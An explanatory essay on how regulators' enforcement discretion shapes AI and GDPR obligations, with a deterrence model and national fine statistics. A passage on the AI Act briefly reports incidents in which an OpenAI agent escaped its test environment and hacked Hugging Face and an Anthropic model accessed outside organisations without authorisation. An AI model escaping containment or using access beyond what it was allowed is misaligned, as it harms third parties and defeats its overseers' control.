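# How regulator discretion at enforcement time changes what AI rules actually require

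## What can a regulator still decide once an AI rule is written?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require developers to provide "appropriate" safeguards or "adequate" protection without specifying how much is enough. The officials who enforce these laws decide what those words mean for each company. Lawyers call this freedom enforcement discretion. Every field of regulation has some of it, but AI law has a lot, and much of what a developer must do depends on how officials use it.

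For example, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of some general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models) to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Suppose two competent officials inspect the same provider. One worries about theft, so she asks for guarded server rooms and tight limits on which employees can copy the model. Her colleague worries that the model itself will escape its test environment and attack someone else's systems. He wants sealed test environments and a log of everything the model does, perhaps months before any customer uses it. Both officials have read "adequate" in good faith, but a company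 that has satisfied the first may have done almost nothing that the second wants.

The European Commission has both worries. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission's first questions to developers were mainly about preventing humans or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October 2026, she said the security questions also included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

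### Rules, principles and the people who apply them

A rule is a legal command specific enough that a company can tell in advance whether it complies. A principle, which lawyers also call a standard, is a broad command, and officials and courts decide what it requires when they apply it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has both. A company that discovers a breach of personal data must notify the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, which is close to a rule. It must also take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect data, which is a principle. Even the 72-hour duty requires some judgment, because it does not apply if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to anyone. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum in *From Principles to Rules*.

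Enforcement discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose whom to investigate, how to read the law, whether to act and what remedy to seek. A company's written obligation is what the text of the law requires. Its effective obligation is what it must do in practice to avoid a consequence it cares about, given how officials enforce the law. Discretion can make the effective obligation lighter than the written one, if nobody checks, or heavier, if an official reads the text broadly and the company would rather comply than fight.

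In Europe, these officials work mainly in national data protection authorities and the AI Office. The data protection authorities are independent bodies that enforce the GDPR. Cross-border cases against a company are run by its lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. The authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board, which publishes guidance on how it thinks the law should be read and can settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

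The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so older bodies with broad mandates handle much of the regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad principle, the ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Many of its technology cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties, usually without admitting that it broke the law. State attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers and are mostly elected, enforce state consumer protection law. Some legislatures have also put them in charge of new AI statutes.

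### From choosing a target to defending the result

A regulator first decides whom to examine. The AI Office cannot examine everyone, as 40 of its staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the Commission first used its new powers, in August 2026, it sent safety and security questions to some developers of the most advanced models but not others. Virkkunen explained to Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A developer that is selected must do more because it has to prove its compliance, while one that never expects to be questioned can get away with much less.

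A regulator can also decide what information to demand. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office's letters of 24 August. He had found the office "very cooperative" until then. He reads the letters as assuming that providers had prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or matched its three chapters in some other way. The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show they meet their duties, but asking about it in this way already makes it a benchmark. Questions can raise what the rules require in practice before anyone has alleged a breach, because a developer that must describe how it monitors its models needs to have some monitoring in place. Developers tend to give lower priority to subjects that officials never ask about.

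A regulator can also decide what a vague term covers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act does not cover a model that is still in testing, because it exempts research. In a Reuters interview published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. Article 55 supports her view by listing a model's "development" among the sources of risk that providers must assess. The Act's preamble gives her weaker support. A passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu asks for cybersecurity protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle",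 which leaves the official to decide when protection is appropriate. On Virkkunen's reading, a laboratory must secure its experiments to the Commission's satisfaction, rather than only what it releases.

Regulators decide whether to open a case separately from how they interpret the law. An official who sees a probable breach can start formal proceedings, make a phone call or wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents about the incidents covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office found the documents insufficient and moved to formal requests, which the article describes as an investigation of both companies. Formal steps warn other developers in a way that an informal exchange of documents may not. If the office had accepted the documents, that level of disclosure would have become the norm.

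Once a case is open, the official can settle it. A settlement can require more of a company than the law does, since the company may agree to extra duties to end the case. It can also require less, when an official short of time or evidence accepts modest promises instead of pursuing a contested finding.

A regulator can still choose from a wide range of remedies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September 2026 that the Commission could require developers to reduce risks and, "in extreme cases", could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. So the same inadequate security might lead to an improvement plan for one company and the loss of the European market for another.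 A detailed order to fix a problem acts as a rule for that company alone, while a small fine may let a company pay and carry on, though how companies weigh that prospect also depends on how likely they are to be caught.

Officials also decide what to publish. Virkkunen has described the topics of the August requests without naming the recipients. A published decision with reasons sets a stricter standard for every developer that reads it and recognizes its own situation, though a published decision to close a case can relax the standard just as widely. A confidential letter changes the duties of one company, and its competitors have to guess what the regulator expects.

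The official's last choice is whether to defend the decision in court if the company sues. A win makes the demanding reading of the rule apply to everyone, while a loss or a quiet withdrawal rules that reading out. An official who expects to lose will probably ask for less from the start.

### Why legislators leave the room, and what companies lose by it

There are good reasons to leave so much open. Schuett and colleagues write that specific rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would best serve the goal. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, they recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as knowledge accumulates.

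The paper acknowledges that this advice rests on assumptions, including that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed requirements, and that they have limited expertise and access to information. Both can be true, but they are in tension, because a regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise a bad safeguard. This is presumably why the paper calls for urgently building regulatory capacity. Without that capacity, whoever knows most will largely determine what the principle requires, and for now that is usually the developer.

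Politics is a less flattering reason for writing rules in broad terms. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, describes a lively dispute during the AI Act negotiations over which uses of AI pose an unacceptable risk and which only a high one. The Act then left much of the detail to guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards. Broad wording lets both sides of such a dispute vote for the same text and continue the argument later, before officials instead of voters. According to The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act’s Impact*, Oskar Gstrein, Noman Halleem and Andrej Zwitter of the University of Groningen call the systemic-risk category "vague and complex" and expect regulators' interpretation to shape it. They warn that leaving interpretation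 to unelected "technocrats" could weaken the law's democratic legitimacy.

This flexibility gives companies less notice of what they must do. Under a principle, a developer may learn what its duty was only when the regulator asks why it has not complied. Companies also lose some assurance of equal treatment, since different officials can judge two developers with identical practices, or the same official can judge them in different years. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty. That is probably right for a company with a large legal department, but it is less obvious for the smaller firms among the 30 or more that received the Commission's copyright questions.

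### The freedom not to enforce

The people a law is meant to protect have their own complaint, that officials might do nothing. American and European courts have both accepted that officials are sometimes allowed not to act, but on noticeably different terms.

In the United States, the starting point is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, for which it had not approved them. The FDA refused. An appeals court found the refusal unlawful, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every technical violation, and that it is better equipped than a court to judge whether its resources are best spent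 on a particular case, whether it would win, and whether the case fits its wider policy. The Court added that an agency generally does not coerce anyone by declining to act, and that courts have something to review when it does act.

An AI developer can therefore usually challenge a federal agency that demands too much, but a member of the public who thinks the agency demands too little usually cannot challenge it in court. Congress can override the presumption against review by giving the agency guidelines to follow, as it did in a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue on finding probable cause. The Court also left open whether the presumption holds when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption, which he thought was at odds with the rule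 of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce and defer to any agency that had not abused its discretion.

The European case began with a savings bank in the German state of Hesse, where an employee had looked at a customer's data several times without authorization. The bank told the state's data protection authority but not the customer, because it had concluded that the breach posed no high risk to him. He found out by accident and complained. The authority replied that the bank's assessment was "not manifestly incorrect", a lenient test that itself lowered what the rule required in practice. The authority took no action, although the customer wanted the bank fined.

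The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2024 that the customer had no right to have the company fined (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen*, circulated by the Council of the European Union, 2024). An authority that finds a breach need not use its corrective powers every time, but it must "react appropriately" and use those powers where doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It may hold back only "exceptionally", for instance where the company has already ended the breach and taken steps to prevent another. Its decisions on complaints are subject to full judicial review, so the customer could have a German court check whether the authority had stayed within its limits.

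American courts presume that a federal agency need not justify inaction to them, while a European data protection authority that has found a breach needs a reason for not using its powers. *Heckler*, however, interprets a statute on federal agencies and does not bind state attorneys general in enforcing state law. The Hesse judgment interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle how much inaction the AI Act permits the AI Office.

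## How does the prospect of enforcement change what a company does?

A company can't know in advance whether an official will act against it, so it has to treat enforcement as a gamble. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard way of thinking about this. He assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in other ways, and he meant this to cover every violation from murder to tax evasion. Suppose an offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing f. The offender's expected utility is then

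pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U measures how much he values a given sum. A higher p or a higher f makes the offence less attractive. For a company that cares only about averages, a 10 percent chance of a €100 million fine deters as much as a certain fine of €10 million.

Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly thought the probability of conviction mattered more than the punishment. In a footnote he added that both might vary with the judge, jury and prosecutor the offender happens to get, which is a small-scale example of enforcement discretion. He also asked how many offences a society should permit, given that catching offenders costs money. On his account, a regulator that lets some breaches go may be spending its budget well.

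Becker's offender knows which acts are offences, whereas a developer that must take "appropriate" measures has to guess which measures qualify. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the cost of that guessing with the cost of writing a precise rule in advance. Under a rule, the regulator works out once, before anyone acts, what good testing consists of. Under a principle (Kaplow's "standard"), every company has to predict the answer, and the official has to work it out again in each case. Rules therefore tend to be worth the effort of writing when many companies often face the same question. By that logic, principles are a reasonable choice for a few frontier developers with fast-changing models, and rules are a better choice for thousands of employers using similar recruitment software. Kaplow treats the timing of the regulator's decision separately from the complexity of the law,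 since a rule can be one line or fifty pages long.

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined what companies do when they can only roughly predict where the legal line will fall. They had published the mathematics a year earlier in a working paper for the FTC's economics bureau (Calfee and Craswell, 1985, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*). In their model, uncertainty has two opposing effects. A company might escape punishment, so it is tempted to take less care than it should. But taking more care also lowers its chance of being found in breach, so it may do better by taking more care than the law probably requires. Earlier models of deterrence had typically overlooked the second effect.

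### One duty and four budgets

Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing before a model's release, and a developer spends x million euros on it. The developer expects the official to demand about €20 million of testing but isn't sure. Its beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of s. The demand then has about a two-thirds chance of lying within s of 20, so a larger s means a vaguer duty. If x falls short of the demand, the regulator acts with probability p and the fine is €100 million. That is the AI Act's maximum for a provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of about €3.3 billion. The developer chooses x to minimise

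x + 100p[1 − Φ((x − 20)/s)]

The first term is what the developer spends on testing, and the second is the fine it should expect on average. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, so Φ((x − 20)/s) is the chance that spending x will satisfy the official, and one minus that is the chance that it won't. With s = 5, for example, a developer that spends €25 million has an 84 percent chance of having done enough and a 16 percent chance of having fallen short.

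| Chance of action (p) | Uncertainty (s) | Best spending (€ million) | Chance of falling short | Testing plus expected fine (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 28.3 | 5% | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31.3 | 23% | 42.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 79% | 39.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | almost 100% | 20.0 |

The written obligation is the same in all four cases. With p = 0.5 and s = 5, a developer that has already spent €20 million can cut its expected fine by about €4 million by spending one million more. It keeps spending until another million would save only a million, at €28.3 million. With s = 15, the next million after €20 million saves less, but the official might plausibly demand far more than €20 million, so the developer spends €31.3 million. With s = 25, an extra million never cuts the expected fine by more than about €0.8 million, so the developer does best by spending nothing. When p is only 0.2,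 the expected fine can't exceed €20 million, which is less than it would cost to be reasonably safe.

If p stays at 0.5 and s rises, the developer's best spending climbs to about €32 million, slips to just under €30 million, and drops abruptly to zero once s passes about 17. Spending also jumps at a threshold in p, the chance of action. With s = 5, the developer spends nothing until p reaches about 0.29, and then it spends €26.5 million. A slight change in an official's apparent willingness to act can therefore lead the developer to start or end a large testing programme.

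The example's bell curve is artificial because it has no lower limit. With s = 25, there is a 21 percent chance that the demand is zero or less. The nearest real equivalent is an official who decides that the law doesn't cover the model at all. Some lawyers read the AI Act that way for models still in testing.

Changing the fine doesn't easily fix the problem. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, so that an offender who is caught half the time pays double the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this fine can be far too high when companies already have a reason to over-comply. They recommend basing a flat fine on how much a little extra care changes the odds of punishment. If €20 million is the right amount to spend on testing, their formula gives a fine of about €25 million for the first developer in the table. But the formula accounts only for small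 changes in spending, and at that fine the developer would do better to abandon testing and expect to lose €12.5 million. No flat fine makes it spend exactly €20 million. With a fine below about €59 million it spends nothing, and with a higher one it spends at least €26.5 million. The regulator can bring the developer's spending closer to €20 million by making its demands clearer.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

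A company can't work out s from the text of a law. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that beyond a certain point more precise rules don't bring more certainty, because detail creates gaps and inconsistencies. Certainty depends on whether regulators, companies and tribunals share an understanding of what the words mean. She writes mainly about the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, which was increasingly relying on broad principles such as treating customers fairly.

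She identifies seven paradoxes in this kind of regulation, and the first is that a general principle can acquire a very specific meaning. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, set no minimum proportion of shares that a company had to offer to the public. But the London Stock Exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10 percent, and advisers in that market knew it. For them s was close to zero, while a newcomer who read the same rules would not have known about the threshold.

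Black's second paradox is that regulators can also add to the confusion by explaining themselves. The FSA explained fair treatment in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff searched each one for hints of a change. Lawyers had particular trouble because they expect courts to follow precedent and settled methods of interpretation, whereas regulators often reason from the purpose of a principle and may decide each case afresh.

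The third paradox resembles the over-compliance in the worked example. Principles give companies freedom over how to comply, but companies that don't know what the regulator will accept tend to behave cautiously and alike. Black mentions anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive compliance systems from consultants. Similarly, the €8 million that the first developer spends above the expected demand may go to tests that other companies have already shown to an official, and to the accompanying documents, without making its model safer.

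Black gives a good example of what discretion in enforcement can achieve. Five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody writing the rules had imagined the strategy. The Financial Services Authority relied on two principles, about due care and risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take away its £9.96 million profit.

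The same power looks less attractive to a company that has relied on a regulator's inaction. Black describes how an earlier British regulator ordered firms to review pensions they had mis-sold for years without regulatory action. The industry accused it of applying the law retrospectively. It had enough political backing to persist, but she thinks a less confident regulator might have given up. Principles lose credibility if nobody enforces them, but companies will demand detailed rules if a regulator punishes every wrong guess about what the principles require.

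The fifth and sixth paradoxes concern the company's internal workings. Because principles call for judgment rather than box-ticking, they can make a strong compliance department more important and overwhelm a weak one. They also create what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that the regulator will later reject the company's reading of them. A company that manages this like any other business risk must decide how much to accept, and non-compliance becomes one of the options. The developer in the worked example reasons this way. Black worries that such calculations could erode the ethical culture that principles are supposed to encourage, although she notes that companies under detailed rules make them too.

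Black's last paradox is that principles can build trust between companies and regulators but hardly work unless some trust already exists. The financial crisis damaged that trust in Britain, and *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (Black, 2010) later described the approach's decline in financial regulation.

### Persuasion before punishment

The developer in the example makes one guess and then may be fined, but many regulators talk to a company first. *Responsive regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) develops this practice into a strategy, which it pictures as a pyramid. At the base, officials persuade the company and appeal to its sense of responsibility. If that fails, they move up through warnings and increasingly severe penalties, and near the top they can put the company out of business. The theory draws on repeated games, in which a player can start by cooperating,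 retaliate when the other side cheats, and forgive when it cooperates again. Persuasion works better when companies believe officials would use the harshest sanctions, so officials seldom need to use them.

If the regulator in the first row of the table always explained what it wanted and allowed time to provide it before imposing a fine, the developer could wait. Half the time nobody would come, and half the time it would spend about €20 million on what the official asked for, so its expected cost would fall from €30.7 million to €10 million. The developer would no longer have a reason to over-comply, or to test before anyone asked. That might be tolerable for missing paperwork, but it is a poor result for testing that is supposed to happen before a model's release.

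The pyramid therefore depends on officials treating a company that tried to comply and guessed wrong better than one that waited to be caught. To do this, they have to judge motives, which takes discretion and a lot of information. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's view that negotiation over principles suits companies that are well informed and well intentioned. For ill-informed and unwilling companies, Baldwin recommends escalating quickly and relying on precise rules, because a rule that specifies the size of fire doors leaves less to argue about than one that requires "a safe system of work".

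Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* page lists later research that he regards as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy's success depends on whether the regulator has built up the capacity to align the law with the moral views of the people it regulates. A new AI regulator will have had little time to build that capacity.

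### What the arithmetic leaves out

The zeros in the table mean that the prospect of a fine adds nothing to what the developer would spend on testing anyway. Any serious developer would spend something, because customers want a model that works, a public failure damages the company's reputation, and its own engineers may object or leave if it releases something reckless. People harmed by the model may also sue, and a judge would then form a separate view of what was adequate.

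These other pressures can also make weak enforcement more effective. Suppose customers already insist on €15 million of testing. The developer facing a 20 percent chance of action, which spent nothing before, now spends €24.8 million. It has already paid for most of what the official is likely to demand, so the remaining €10 million or so is worth spending to avoid the fine. The developer with s = 25 spends only the €15 million its customers require, because spending more would still reduce its chance of a fine too little to be worthwhile. Companies with different customers may therefore respond to the same regulator in opposite ways.

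A company's response also depends on whether the fine is flat or grows with the shortfall. If the fine starts at zero and grows, a company that narrowly misses the standard pays almost nothing and has little reason to leave a margin. Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to under-compliance. Companies over-comply only if their costs jump at the line between passing and failing. The AI Act caps fines without fixing them, so developers also have to guess whether officials will punish small shortfalls lightly. Even with a small fine, costs could jump at that line if a formal finding of a breach scared customers away.

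In the example, the chance of action is also the same whether a developer falls slightly short or does no testing. Real officials probably go after the worst cases first. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov report that under such targeted enforcement, greater legal uncertainty harms companies. Targeting also makes a collapse in testing less likely. If spending nothing made action certain, the expected fine in the third row would double to about €79 million, and the developer would be better off doing substantial testing.

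Another difficulty is that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, according to *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Presumably advisers find out how much officials tolerate and tell their clients. The article also says that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, and it suggests that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. Repeating that the law is ambiguous is cheaper, but it works less well on a company that has already stopped trying to comply.

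### Who gains from a vague duty

The example also treats the expected demand of €20 million as fixed, although companies can influence what officials consider adequate. Repeat players, companies that deal with the same regulator repeatedly, are best placed to do this, and they also learn more about its views. Suppose long contact with the regulator has reduced a large developer's uncertainty to s = 5, while a newcomer reading the same law has s = 15. With p = 0.5, the vague duty costs the large developer €30.7 million in testing and expected fines, compared with €42.6 million for the newcomer.

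Suppose the regulator proposes a clear rule requiring €35 million of testing. Compared with the vague duty, the rule saves the newcomer €7.6 million and costs the large developer an extra €4.3 million. One would expect the newcomer to support the rule and the large developer to argue for flexibility. If the large developer can also persuade officials that €15 million of testing is normally enough, the vague duty costs it only €25.7 million, and it has reason to oppose any clear rule that would cost it more.

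But a repeat player sometimes prefers a clear rule. A clear rule requiring €25 million would be cheaper for both companies if neither could influence the official. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, say we should not be surprised when large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and accept less favourable rules in exchange. A large company's support for vague wording is therefore weak evidence that the wording is harmless. The company may know, or expect to shape, what the words will require.

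A wrong guess about enforcement is more dangerous for a small firm, because a fine that a large developer could absorb might close it. The small firm therefore can't treat a 10 percent chance of losing €100 million as a cost of €10 million. It may copy an expensive compliance package it doesn't need, or stay out of the market. It may also risk doing too little, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Precise rules would reduce the guessing, but not all of them would help. An official applying a principle can accept €2 million of testing from a small firm with a modest model, whereas a rule requiring €20 million from every firm would put it out of business.

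## How differently do European authorities enforce the same data protection law?

The developer in the worked example faced a single regulator and had to guess how often it acted and how much it demanded. Under the GDPR, companies in 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are subject to the same law, but each country has its own data protection authority, and Germany has several. If enforcement discretion matters as much as the theory predicts, companies under different authorities should face different requirements in practice.

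The GDPR leaves authorities plenty of room to differ, even on penalties. For the more serious breaches, a fine can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Below that ceiling, the law requires only that a fine be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and that authorities weigh factors such as how serious the breach was and whether the company acted deliberately. An authority can also issue a warning, a reprimand, an order to comply or a ban on using the data, with or without a fine.

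### How a cross-border case works

An authority handles purely domestic complaints alone. When a case affects people in several countries, the lead authority investigates, shares its findings and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise "relevant and reasoned" objections. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it revises the draft and circulates it again. If it rejects them, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues a binding decision. The lead authority's final decision must then follow the EDPB's.

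In urgent cases, any authority can also impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the EDPB to order final ones.

The lead authority has a lot of influence under this system because it runs the inquiry and writes the first draft of the decision. The other authorities mostly react to what it has chosen to investigate. According to the EDPB's annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026), authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions under the lead-authority procedure. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions that year.

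### Four Irish fines and 542 Slovak ones

The same report lists the fines that each country's authorities imposed in 2025. There were 2,161, with a reported total value of about €1.146 billion. (The amounts in its country table add up to €1.161 billion. The gap is almost as large as Poland's total, so the lower figure may leave out most of Poland's fines.) The average fine was a little over €530,000, but national averages ranged from less than €1,000 to more than €130 million.

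| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,350 | €7,800 |

These figures don't establish that either Ireland or Slovakia is the strictest country in Europe. Almost all of the Irish total is a single €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring users' data to China, and the other three Irish fines average about €258,000. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have their European bases in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads the cases against the companies with the largest turnovers. It has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines since 2018, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data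 Breach Survey 2026* (2026). An authority that deals mainly with local firms could be much stricter and still never impose fines that large.

The French total is also misleading because about €475 million of it comes from fines under a different law. Surfshark's *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026) counts the fines on Google (€200 million and €125 million) and the clothing retailer SHEIN (€150 million) as GDPR fines, but France imposed them under national rules on cookies and electronic advertising, which implement the EU's ePrivacy Directive. That directive has no lead authority, so France could act against companies whose European bases are in Ireland. The remaining French fines average roughly €145,000, close to the Spanish figure.

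Counts of published fines are even worse. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, found just over 330 fines for 2025 in a public tracker. That is less than a sixth of the EDPB's count, even though the tracker includes British fines and the EDPB's table doesn't. Surfshark also says that Slovenia's authority has never fined anyone, but the EDPB lists 80 Slovenian fines in 2025 alone.

Fine totals also leave out much of what authorities do. In a case about Microsoft's software in Austrian schools, the Austrian authority ordered access to personal data, better information for users and the removal of unnecessary cookies. The EDPB's summary mentions no fine, so the case adds nothing to Austria's total, even though it could affect many schools.

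Finally, a company may never pay its fine. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that some of the 2025 fines are under appeal. Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising, but the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

According to the CNPD (2026), the court sided with it on the substance, agreeing that Amazon couldn't justify its advertising by claiming a "legitimate interest" in using people's data and had not informed them properly. The court set aside the fine because the EU's Court of Justice had since clarified that authorities must establish intent or negligence before fining a company, which the CNPD had not done. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the CNPD had also failed to consider the full range of other measures open to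 it. It must now reconsider the penalty.

By the time of the hearing, Amazon had changed its practices to comply with an order the CNPD issued with the fine. Amazon's effective obligation rose in 2021 and has stayed higher, although it currently owes no fine.

### What the 1.3 percent figure measures

Totals are a poor guide to how likely a company is to be fined. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb, a privacy campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated from EDPB statistics that an average of 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The highest rate was 6.84 percent in Slovakia, followed by Bulgaria (4.19 percent) and Cyprus (3.12 percent). The lowest was 0.03 percent in the Netherlands, with France at 0.10 percent and Ireland at 0.26 percent.

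The "cases" here are all the complaints that authorities received plus the investigations they opened themselves. Some complaints will be unfounded, and others will concern problems that a company can fix in a day, so a company that has broken the law may face a risk of a fine higher than 1.3 percent once someone complains. But the figure excludes every breach that nobody reported, so the chance of a fine for an average breach could be much lower. The figure is therefore not the p in Becker's formula.

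noyb also has an interest in the matter. It wants more fines, and it says its own litigation produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion that authorities imposed in those years. Its comparison with traffic law is unfair: Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines from 15,128 complaints. A speed camera records an offence, while a complaint is only an allegation.

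The differences between countries are harder to dismiss. Authorities may define a complaint differently, but their counting methods would have to differ enormously to explain why the Slovak rate is more than 200 times the Dutch one. Slovakia seems to impose frequent but tiny fines, while Ireland imposes few but large ones. noyb's ranking by value is much less reliable. It put Luxembourg second in Europe, with an average of €124 million a year, but the six-year total is almost exactly the amount of the Amazon fine, which the court has since annulled.

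Another noyb project allows a better comparison because many authorities received similar complaints. In 2020, noyb filed 101 complaints about websites whose Google or Facebook tools sent visitors' data to the United States. As of August 2023, noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) listed nine wins, three partial wins, one loss and 73 complaints still pending. Sweden had closed all six of its cases and Luxembourg all three, while Poland had closed none of five and Belgium none of four.

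Another ten complaints ended when the authority stopped investigating, mostly because the website had dropped the tools. In those cases the complaint had changed the website's behaviour, but no other company learned whether the transfers were legal. There are too few complaints per country to rank authorities reliably, but a website owner in Stockholm could have an answer while one in Warsaw, accused of much the same thing, was still waiting after three years.

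### One file, two decisions

Disputes between authorities are the clearest evidence available of how discretion affects enforcement, because the authorities are assessing the same company on the same evidence under the same articles of the GDPR. National averages, by contrast, compare different companies accused of different things.

For example, the Irish authority investigated WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta (then called Facebook). In its draft decision, the authority found that WhatsApp had given users only 59 percent of the required information about how it used their data, and had given none to non-users whose phone numbers it collected from users' contact lists. The authority considered this negligent and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

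The EDPB's *Décision contraignante n° 01/2021* (2021) records that several other authorities thought the fine was far too low. Germany called it "hardly noticeable" and argued that the Facebook group could absorb several such fines before its profitability fell by even one percentage point. It said a dissuasive fine should cost at least several percent of annual profit. Hungary thought WhatsApp had acted intentionally and wanted a fine closer to 4 percent of turnover. Italy also doubted that WhatsApp had merely been negligent, because an earlier Dutch inquiry had concluded that non-users' phone numbers were personal data.

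The Irish authority replied that turnover mattered mainly for calculating the maximum fine, and that Germany was importing an idea from its own national law. It also thought that giving more weight to the Dutch inquiry would make the decision harder to defend in the Irish courts. These are all defensible positions. The authorities disagreed about what "proportionate" and "dissuasive" mean, and the GDPR doesn't define either term.

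They also disagreed about how to fine a company for several linked breaches. The GDPR limits the total fine to the amount specified for the gravest breach. The Irish authority had based its fine on the gravest breach alone. The EDPB decided that the provision only sets a ceiling, and that the fine must take all the breaches into account.

The EDPB also changed the findings against WhatsApp. It did not accept that lossy hashing, the technique WhatsApp used to scramble non-users' phone numbers, made them anonymous, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Newsletter-2021* (2021). Ireland also had to add a finding that WhatsApp hadn't properly described the legitimate interests it relied on, according to GRC World Forums. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million, which was 4.5 times the top of Ireland's proposed range and 7.5 times the bottom.

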